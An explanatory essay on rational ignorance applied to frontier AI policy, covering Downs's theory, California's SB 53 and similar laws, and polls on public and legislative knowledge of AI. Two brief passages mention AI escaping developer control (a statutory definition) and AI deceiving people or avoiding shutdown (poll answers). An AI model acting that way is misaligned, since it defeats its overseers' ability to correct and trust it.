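# Rational ignorance among voters and legislators in frontier AI policy

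## What rational ignorance is and what AI policy asks people to know

Rational ignorance means staying uninformed about something because learning about it would take more time and effort than the knowledge is worth to you. The idea comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who built a theory of elections around it in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and economists, lawyers and political theorists have debated it since. It matters for AI policy because voters and the legislators they elect now decide what developers of the most capable AI systems must test, publish and report, but few of them have much to gain from learning how those systems work.

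### Downs's argument

Downs started from the economic rule that an act is worth doing as long as it returns more than it costs. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957), an article that previewed his book, applied this rule to gathering facts. Even free facts take time to absorb, so nobody gathers everything relevant before deciding. Voters get a tiny return on political facts because a single vote almost never settles an election. In the book, Downs described the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes" (p. 246, reprinted by the economics blogger DBx, 2017).

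Downs used "rational" to mean efficient, not wise, and he thought the result was bad for the country. If most citizens knew which policies served them, governments would have to follow those policies or lose office, and everyone in the majority would benefit. But each of them would benefit whether or not they had studied the policies, so each leaves the studying to others and it does not get done. Governments solve the same problem in national defence by taxing people. Downs saw no similar way to compel people to become informed, because nobody can measure knowledge well or agree on how much each citizen should have. The most any democracy had tried was compulsory civics classes in school.

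Downs did not expect voters to know nothing. People pick up "free" information from talk at work, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio, and rationally ignorant voters don't seek out more. The public probably learns most of what it knows about AI this way. Downs also recognized that some people do study politics, because they enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other voters, or lobby. A lobbyist can find it worthwhile to spend months learning facts that would be of no use to a voter.

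Ilya Somin, a law professor who defends the theory, gives an everyday example in *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013). He was content to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having watched most of its competitors, because nothing depended on his being right. If he alone had been choosing the Oscar for Best Picture, he would have studied the contenders much more carefully.

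### Stupidity, inadvertent ignorance and rational irrationality

Rational ignorance is no sign of stupidity, since Somin would have been equally clever in both cases. The same person can be well informed in one role and ignorant in another, so even a brilliant surgeon or senator can be rationally ignorant of AI. Somin points out that Americans were quick to use the internet as consumers but mostly did not bother as voters, and that their political knowledge has stayed roughly flat for decades despite far more schooling. Someone who shopped at random would soon be in trouble, while someone who voted at random would notice no difference.

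Inadvertent ignorance is harder to tell apart from rational ignorance because the two look the same from the outside. An inadvertently ignorant person does not realise that there is more worth knowing. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thinks that this explains most of what voters do not know. Downs's theory assumes that people know their vote is unlikely to count, since only then could they decide that study is a waste of time. Friedman (2013), in *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, objects that most people seem not to know this. He cites a survey in which 70% of American voters said that their votes "really matter", and a Pew poll from July 2012, four months before the presidential election, in which 90% of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama. He argues that people who think they know enough have not chosen to know too little, but do not realise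 that society is complicated.

Somin replied that how much knowledge is "enough" depends on the stakes, as it did with the Oscar. He said people can act on this without having read Downs, just as merchants profited from trade long before economists had a theory of it. He added that accidental oversight cannot explain ignorance of obvious facts. In 2010 two-thirds of the American public did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most said that the economy was the election's most important issue.

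Somin has the stronger argument about the economy, but AI is a harder case for him. He concedes that inadvertent error might explain why voters ignore "highly abstruse" bodies of knowledge, and the methods companies use to test models for dangerous abilities are about as abstruse as public policy gets. Somebody who has never heard of such tests cannot have weighed up whether to read about them. Both sorts of ignorance are probably at work, but nobody can tell in what proportions from how little people know. The proportions matter because the remedies differ. A warning may be enough for people who did not realise what they were missing, as health warnings were for many smokers, but it does little for people who already realise it and would rather spend their time on something else. One rough test is to tell someone what they are missing and see whether they look for more.

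Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks ignorance is only part of the trouble. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) noted that political beliefs often combine little information with systematic bias and great certainty. He explains this as rational irrationality, in which people hold false beliefs because they like them. They can easily do this in politics because being wrong has little effect on their own lives. Unlike rationally ignorant voters, who have no firm opinion or guess, these voters are sure they are right.

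The difference matters when many people vote. Suppose one voter in ten is well informed and the other nine toss coins. In a large electorate the coin-tossers split about evenly, giving each of two candidates about 45% of the vote, so whoever wins most of the informed tenth wins the election. Economists call this argument the miracle of aggregation, and it appears in Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*. It depends on the mistakes being random. If the uninformed split 60 to 40 because one candidate's story is more pleasant to believe, that candidate wins with 54% even if every informed voter chooses the other.

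As evidence that voters' mistakes lean one way, Caplan uses a 1996 survey that put the same questions to 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. This shows only that they disagreed, so Caplan has to argue separately that the public is wrong. He checks whether the economists' incomes, job security or politics could explain their views and finds that they mostly do not. Still, his argument depends heavily on treating the economists as correct, including on whether technology causes lasting unemployment, which the public feared and the economists did not. On AI, some people enjoy thinking that it is all hype and others that it will solve everything, and neither group suffers personally for voting on a mistaken belief.

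### The terms in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the few companies that build them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the developers of the models the Commission considers most risky as "a handful of companies". A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts through training until the model produces useful text, code or images.

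A statute has to specify which models it covers. It usually does so with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law treats a model as frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, and treats the figure as a presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, according to its *Article 51*. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

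A safety framework is a document in which a developer states how it will test for and limit severe risks. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and requires it to address catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

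Model evaluations are tests of what a model can or will do. Evaluators might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or ask it the questions a weapon-maker would need answered and compare its replies with an expert's. Under a typical framework, a model that reaches a set threshold in these tests triggers extra protections that the developer has described in advance.

Four laws now use these terms. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has much the same core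 requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor annually start a year later. Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers of models above its threshold to evaluate the models and report serious incidents, among other duties.

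### Four kinds of knowledge and one clause

A decision about such a law can call on four kinds of knowledge:

- How the technology works, for instance whether a test can reliably bring out an ability that a model has.
- What the bill says, including who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't.
- What outcomes one wants, such as how much delay or expense is worth bearing to make a disaster less likely.
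- Whom to trust on the rest.

A legislator can know what a rule would do and still have to decide whether the result is worth having. The law professor Stephenson (2023) calls good information the lifeblood of effective governance, and in the same passage denies that public decisions could ever be value-free exercises. People often confuse factual knowledge with value judgment, as if someone who cannot explain how a model learns should not have a view on AI policy.

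One clause of SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(2), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds concern abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. The separate compute threshold only determines which companies the law covers.

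A legislator voting on this clause most needs to know that it lists no abilities and sets no levels, leaving the company to choose both. A member who votes for it believing that California has set a danger threshold has misread it, and knowing more computer science would not have corrected the mistake. The member also needs a view on whether a threshold set by the company is good enough, and an adviser who can say whether anyone can measure such abilities yet. Legislators do not need to run the tests themselves.

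The lawyers who draft for the legislator need to know the text in more detail. California's legislature requires a description of how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, while New York's requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Whether that difference would force a company to publish more is a legal question that engineering expertise does little to answer.

An evaluator needs technical knowledge that the others can do without, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability or failing a test because the questions were badly put. The evaluator needs to understand the clause only well enough to know what to look for. The evaluator's opinion on how many deaths would justify holding back a product counts no more than any other citizen's.

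Voters need to know what they want and whom to believe. In Downs's account, they compare parties' ideologies because comparing every policy of every party takes too long. This shortcut works only while a party's conduct matches its stated beliefs, and a party that abandons them abruptly looks unreliable. Political scientists call such a signal a cue, and it may come from a union, a church or a scientist as well as a party. A law can also make trust easier. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a developer and its auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. An Illinois resident who knows this has some reason to believe the audit, even without being able to carry one out.

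So nobody in the chain needs all four kinds of knowledge, and acquiring them all would take years and duplicate what other people already know. The arrangement is weakest when people pass demands or questions to one another. A voter who wants AI "kept safe" may not see that requiring companies to publish a plan is different from requiring them to meet a standard. A legislator may ask a technical expert how much risk is acceptable and get a confident answer, though the question is not technical. The arrangement depends mostly on trust, and people who lack the other three kinds of knowledge have the hardest time judging whom to trust.

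Most voters and legislators will not become experts on AI, and if Downs is right, most of them have little reason to. An adviser or citizen who still wants them to make sound decisions has to find out which kind of knowledge they lack for a given decision and then supply it. That knowledge must come from a source that does not stand to gain from the answer, and learning it must take no more time than busy people will spend.

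## Finding out what voters and legislators know

Finding out which knowledge people lack takes four steps, and published surveys on AI often skip at least one of them.

1. List the facts that the decision turns on.
2. Ask factual questions, and don't rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge.
3. Offer "don't know" as an answer.
4. Ask again in different words and see whether the answers hold.

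A fact belongs on the list if learning it could change how someone votes. For a law like California's SB 53, an adviser might ask:

- Who decides which abilities make a model too dangerous: the state, an outside panel or the company? (The company.)
- Does the law itself ban the release of a model that fails its safety tests? (No, though a large developer has to keep to its own framework, which may rule out release.)
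- Can a developer know everything a model is able to do without testing it? (No.)
- Does a start-up with ten employees have to publish a safety framework? (Not unless it has over $500 million in annual revenue.)

None of these questions requires mathematics, and someone who could explain how a neural network learns might still get three of them wrong. Existing tests of AI literacy often measure something else. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) complain that some tests quiz schoolteachers on tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces. Such questions may only identify people who have seen the jargon.

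### Why self-ratings mislead

Zhang and colleagues gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a multiple-choice test and had them rate themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". The correlations between ratings and test results ran from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. One group of 43 teachers rated their own skills highly but did worse on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored about average.

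Teachers who answer an emailed invitation aren't representative of voters, so the exact figures may not apply to voters. But *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) summarises earlier research, much of it on other subjects, in which people's knowledge was only weakly related, or unrelated, to how much they thought they knew. Researchers mostly use self-ratings anyway, because they are quick. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, of which only three measured performance.

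Surveys can reach opposite conclusions about whether people who know more about AI want stricter rules, depending on how knowledge is measured. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and said whether AI could already do each of 16 things. The 24% who got at least 12 right wanted stricter rules than low scorers did. But 46% of those who called themselves advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers.

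Part of the link between knowledge and caution may come from the test's choice of questions. Two of the correct answers are that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down, and someone who is simply frightened of AI would get both right. Any test of what AI can do also goes out of date quickly. In autumn 2025 the pollsters counted as correct the answer that AI could not run a successful company, and anyone reusing the test would have to check that again.

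### What Americans know about chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. Searchlight wrote mainly about attitudes, but it published the data. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education scholar Mishra (2026) tallied the factual answers.

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39% knew that they learn by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules telling chatbots how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. When asked what a chatbot does when it gets a question, 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and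 6% thought a human writes the reply. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means making things up.

These figures probably overstate what the public knows. The shares for what chatbots do and for how they answer each add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one answer and could not choose "don't know". Someone guessing among four answers would be right a quarter of the time, so 28% is hardly better than chance. The wrong answers also clustered on the database answer, and Caplan says that errors that lean one way do not cancel out in a large electorate.

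The database answer may be partly right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates the trained model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, from the product people use, which may also search documents, use other software and store notes about the user. A respondent who has watched a chatbot search the web before replying has some reason to say that it looks things up. Lin also lists "just autocomplete" as a misconception, because people who say it tend to dismiss what the whole system can do. So a person can pick Searchlight's right answer and still draw a bad conclusion about policy. Similar half-truths appear in written rules. Lin points out that two academic publishers warn authors that some models have learned nothing after a certain date, as if the product around the model could not look up anything newer.

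Knowing that chatbots make things up matters a good deal for rules on their use in clinics or courtrooms, but very little for a vote on a frontier AI bill such as SB 53. Knowing how they learn probably matters more than it seems to. Someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's rules will tend to suppose that the company already knows what its model can do, and so see compulsory testing as red tape. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may think the company could just delete the dangerous entries. This is a guess, but anyone could check it in Searchlight's data by comparing the two groups' views on regulation.

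### Firm opinions on thin knowledge

A year after the Searchlight survey, Americans had strong views about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace, which leaves roughly 3% without a view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. Almost three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

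Perhaps 28% know how the technology answers a question, but 64% can judge its pace, partly because many such judgments call for values and trust and very little technical knowledge. People can want an inspector to look at a bridge without knowing what holds it up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is reason enough for them to want an outside check.

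People also judge rules by how they feel about the technology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers and found that whether people thought the EU's AI rules too strict or too lenient depended overwhelmingly on how much they feared losing control of AI. The model can't show which belief came first, but a person can have that fear without having read the AI Act.

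Some ignorance is also hard to detect because people who agree that AI is moving too fast may mean different things by "AI". Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) found that chatbots were the technology that most often came to mind first, but 8% of respondents named robots and science fiction, 7% image and video tools, and 3% search engines.

Finally, people may not consider trade-offs that a poll question leaves out. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of these models and 70% were concerned about the risks. At least 47% must have been both, so a poll that asked only one of the two questions could have made the public seem simply enthusiastic or simply worried. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit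 Fathom in which people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go.

Voters still want regulation when pollsters mention its drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, and 86% supported regulation. In University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties backed all five domestic proposals.

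The most careful test is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals and chose the better one in each pair, so they had to weigh good things against each other instead of approving of all of them. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. People in every country leaned toward safety, though in China the preference was too small to be statistically significant. The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results are limited evidence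 of views on frontier models specifically.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, and the Future of Life Institute's test had a similar result. Neither study shows that teaching people about AI would increase their support, because people who know more also differ in other ways. The public's demand for rules still does not seem to depend on ignorance, but its views on which rules to adopt are much less firm.

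### What wording did to SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill and forerunner of SB 53, would have required developers of very large models to test them for safety and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before the veto, supporters and opponents both polled Californians about the bill, and 77% were in favour in one poll and 28% in another.

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to test the most powerful AI systems and add safeguards if the tests showed that a system could, for example, help create biological weapons. It gave respondents no argument against the proposal. The American Prospect reported in 2024 that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, had commissioned the poll. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, gave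 arguments from both sides.

Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reports a poll that his firm, Bold Decision, ran and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive employers out of the state. They read no arguments for the bill. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language, but the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, so the question was false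 as well as slanted.

In September AIPI tried a better method and wrote its poll questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

| Poll | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Binder Research, May | The case for the bill | 77% | not given |
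| AIPI, July | A case for and a case against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | The case against, with the bill misdescribed | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | A case for and against, agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |
| AIPI with Ball, same poll | The names of well-known backers and critics | 48% | 33% |

Public opinion did not change this much in four months. In AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, from a poll taken the week before the Chamber's, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 37 points above the Chamber's figure, far more than the three-to-five-point margin of error on polls of this size. The joint poll with Ball produced results close to AIPI's own, which is decent evidence that AIPI's balanced wording had not tilted the answers much.

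The drop from 62% to 48% is harder to interpret because the pollsters both added names and changed the question from whether people supported the bill to which side they agreed with more. Still, a fair number of people seem to have shifted when they learned that Nancy Pelosi was against the bill and Elon Musk was for it. Names like these are cues, and following them is reasonable for a bill that few people have read.

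AIPI's July poll also shows that many unsure people will pick an answer when a poll has no "don't know" option. When the pollsters offered "not sure", 22% chose it for the bill as a whole, 34% for the plan to set up a new state division for frontier models, and 38% when asked how their own representative should vote. The pollsters then asked the same people, without that option, whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Practically everyone answered, and 60% said it was just right. A campaigner could cite that 60% in a press release, although only 47% had said that their representatives should vote for the bill.

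Pollsters can test wording cleanly by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the same sample, so that only the wording differs. If the answers differ by 30 points, much of the result comes from the wording rather than from what voters think of the policy. An adviser with no survey budget can do a rough version with a dozen people, describing a bill to half of them in its supporters' words and to the rest in its opponents' words.

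### What legislators know

Legislators are harder to test than voters because few of them would take a quiz and allow their scores to be published. Most of the evidence about them covers whether they use AI and how well informed they feel.

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), an Axios article, reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they did not use AI or had rarely used it. Some of them have a lot of power over AI policy. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law, didn't think he had ever used it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that allocates federal spending, said she needed a primer.

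Two dozen is about 4% of the 585 members of Congress and governors, and reporters choose whom to ask, so this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of non-users. An anonymous Republican senator said that the number of colleagues who use AI was "not very high". But Bobby Scott, 79, said he used it every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. It was also unclear what counted as use. Sheldon Whitehouse and Susan Collins both said that they don't seek AI out but see it when it appears on their screens, and Maxine Waters couldn't remember whether she had used it.

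*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed.

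These are self-ratings from 2023, with the usual weaknesses, and they come from officials who don't write frontier AI law. Still, it's interesting that so many admitted they didn't know enough, unlike the voters in the Pew poll that Friedman cites. Officials who admit this are not inadvertently ignorant in Friedman's sense. They may have had good reason not to learn more, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

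An adviser with access to a legislator can do better than either study by asking the member to explain in their own words what a clause would make a company do. This takes a few minutes and usually shows whether the member has misread the clause.

### Does a regulator have to use AI?

Some of the non-users' colleagues were appalled. One House Democrat told Axios that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly, and the Democratic strategist Rob Flaherty said understanding what AI can do is essential to deciding what to do about it. Pallone replied through a spokesperson that nobody has to "do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more than the technology's.

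Flaherty is right that legislators need some idea of what AI can do, but the survey evidence suggests that using it mostly doesn't supply one, contrary to what the critics assume. In Mishra's tally, 27% of regular chatbot users knew how a chatbot produces its answers, compared with 28% of everyone. On hallucination, users did slightly worse than non-users, 49% to 52%. The high scorers in the Future of Life Institute's survey used AI about as often as other adults did. *The AI Knowledge Paradox* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes research led by the marketing professor Chiara Longoni in which people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them.

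Heavy users of AI tend to have a friendlier attitude toward it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, daily users were among the groups most open to unrestricted development. This may be because enthusiasts use AI more, but a campaign to get every senator using a chatbot might change senators' sympathies more than their knowledge.

One weakness in Pallone's heroin comparison is that heroin's effects have not changed in fifty years, while AI models improve every few months. A member's impression from 2023 is now out of date, and trying a current model is an easy way to correct it. Poor or occasional use can also leave a false impression. Kaine said the only use of AI he was familiar with was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Anyone judging frontier models by that tool would badly underrate them.

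How much legislators gain from using a model themselves depends on the bill. An afternoon of use would show them things a memo might miss about AI in schools or companion chatbots. It would show them almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because developers train their public models to refuse such requests, and most legislators couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. They need an evaluator's findings for that, much as they rely on doctors and chemists when writing drug laws.

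Pallone and Kaine are mostly right that they don't have to use AI to legislate on frontier AI. But that holds only if they have learned about it some other way, and a senator who says he has read a lot is still rating his own knowledge. The quickest check is to ask him who would set the danger thresholds under the bill he is considering.

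## Why a voter gains little by studying AI policy

Few voters could say who sets the danger thresholds under an AI bill, and most of them would gain almost nothing by finding out. Downs's argument fits on one line. Studying pays when:

chance of being pivotal × gain in the chance of choosing rightly × value of the better outcome > cost of studying

A voter's gain from studying AI policy depends on the chance that their vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, and on how much likelier study makes them to pick the better candidate. The main drawback is the time it takes.

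### What one informed vote is worth

A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that one vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

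Suppose ten hours of reading about AI raise a voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 60%, and that the better candidate's AI policy is worth $1,000 to that voter. If the chance that one vote decides the election is 1 in 60 million, the reading returns $1,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60 million, or about a six-thousandth of a cent. If the voter's time is worth $30 an hour, that pays for a five-thousandth of a second of reading. The return stays small under more generous assumptions. A personal stake of $1 million raises it to a sixth of a cent. Gelman (2016) put the chance of a decisive vote in Nevada, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania at 1 in 2 million in 2016, which would bring the return on a $1,000 stake to only a two-hundredth of a cent.

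The answer is different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, it is worth $330 billion in all. The same ten hours then return $550 ($330 billion × 0.1 ÷ 60 million), more than the $300 they cost.

Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan argued that someone who votes for other people's benefit can be acting rationally even in a huge electorate, because more voters lower the chance that one vote decides the election but raise the number of people who gain from a good result. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a short supporting proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. It follows that, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of a decisive vote can't be much lower than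 one divided by the number of voters. When that chance is multiplied by the number of people affected, the size of the electorate roughly cancels out.

Ord's proof covers elections decided by a single count, such as a governor's race, but not the electoral college, where a vote in Oklahoma or Vermont has almost no chance of changing the result. Governors matter a lot in frontier AI policy, though, since American states passed three of the four existing frontier AI laws and one governor's veto stopped SB 1047. A Californian's vote may be worth more than the calculation implies, because a rule for Californian developers also affects people who use their models elsewhere.

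Rational ignorance explains a selfish voter's behaviour very well and a public-spirited voter's less well. The more a voter values benefits to strangers, the less it explains. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at one cent gets $5.50 out of the ten hours of study, which justifies about eleven minutes of reading, while one who values it at 55 cents or more should do all ten hours. Most people are probably much closer to one cent.

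### What AI does to the calculation

The 10 points and the $1,000 are invented, and AI gives reasons to doubt both.

Voters choose between candidates who also have positions on issues other than AI. A voter who strongly prefers one candidate on the cost of living will vote for that candidate whatever they learn about model evaluations, so for that voter the second term is zero. If reading about AI is unlikely to change the vote, and the 10-point gain falls to one point, the $550 falls to $55.

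How often AI could change a vote depends on its salience, or how much it matters to voters when they choose a candidate. In October, Navigator Research asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% chose AI, level with crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation, 44% jobs and 41% healthcare. Yet 66% wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less. Many people therefore want more AI regulation but did not choose AI as one of their five issues, and a candidate who disagrees with them on AI can still expect most of their votes.

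The share of people choosing AI is rising fast, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September. But "AI" covers much more than frontier models. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, a category that included scams as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, while 35% picked the economy and 35% picked effects on society such as fake content. If the 21% who put AI among their top five issues have the same worries as everyone else, perhaps 9% of Americans rank AI that highly and worry mainly about its safety. That is a rough guess, and some of the 9% will be thinking of scams.

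Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. A voter who forms a view on income tax can use it for decades, so ten hours of study spread over five elections comes to two hours per election. A voter who studies AI models before one election has to redo much of the work before the next. Knowledge of the law lasts longer than knowledge of what the models can do, and knowledge of whom to trust may last longer still.

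Expert disagreement also reduces the chance that studying will improve a voter's choice. A voter who reads for ten hours and finds well-informed people on both sides may be no more likely to choose correctly than before. Friedman thinks this is common in politics, and in Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* he asks why professionals so often disagree about whether a policy failed if failure is easy to see. He contrasts voting with shopping, where people learn from experience that they should have read the reviews. A rule that prevents an AI disaster produces no visible event, so a voter can't easily tell it from a rule that was never necessary.

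The return on studying AI policy rises with the size of the harm that a better vote could prevent. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic once it causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is about $3 for each American. Even if electing the better candidate were certain to prevent one incident of that size, this would add less than $2 to the return on ten hours of reading. Cutting the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one percentage point is worth $100 billion, which adds about $167 to the return. But nobody can say with confidence whether the right figure is one point, ten points or a hundredth of a point, and a voter would have to study the subject to judge whether the reading was worthwhile.

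### Do voters think they know enough?

All these calculations assume that voters have some sense of the odds, which Friedman denies. Besides the survey evidence, he offers a logical argument that he calls the paradox of nonrandom voting. Someone who had deliberately learned too little to choose between two candidates would vote at random. Voters may do that for obscure offices, but they don't for president. They prefer one candidate, so they must think they know enough to choose. Friedman concludes that they cannot have chosen to know too little by their own standards.

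The same point applies to people who vote to help others. A vote cast at random is as likely to do harm as good, so they must already think they are more likely than not to choose the better side.

Somin argues that people settle for less knowledge when less is at stake. He imagines an average voter who learns that they will sit on a small committee to pick the next president, and thinks that most people in that position would study far more. He adds that jurors do better than voters partly because each juror's vote matters. He also explains that studying takes much more time than voting, so a modest sense of civic duty is enough to make people vote but not to make them study.

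In Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior*, Friedman argues that jurors read up because they have to justify themselves to other people, and that this doesn't show they doubted their own views. He also replaces "inadvertent ignorance" with "radical ignorance" because he doesn't mean that the ignorance is accidental. He means that people skip a newspaper because they assume nothing in it would change their minds, and they can be wrong about that without any way of noticing.

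Nonrandom voting doesn't refute rational ignorance, though Friedman calls it an "airtight" refutation. A person can think one candidate 55% likely to be better, vote accordingly, and know that a week's reading might reverse the choice. People pick restaurants this way. Friedman's claim that voters are overconfident is much stronger, and the $550 calculation supports it. He notes that Somin himself accepts that voters aren't simply self-interested. If they care about the country, think their votes matter and doubt their own judgment, they have good reason to read, but most don't. Either they care less about strangers than they suppose or, as Friedman thinks, they don't doubt their judgment.

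The two accounts also differ on what cheaper information would do. In principle it should reduce rational ignorance, and Friedman objects to the theory on the grounds that information has become nearly free while voters know no more. But reading still takes time. For someone who earns $30 an hour, reading a free ten-minute summary takes $5 worth of time, about three million times what a selfish voter gains from it. Making information cheaper won't close that gap, but changing incentives would, as with Somin's committee. Lotteries that give a few citizens a real say work on the same principle.

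Free information alone does little for people who are inadvertently ignorant, because they think they know enough and don't look for it. Once they are warned that they don't know enough, clear material that is quick to read can help them a lot.

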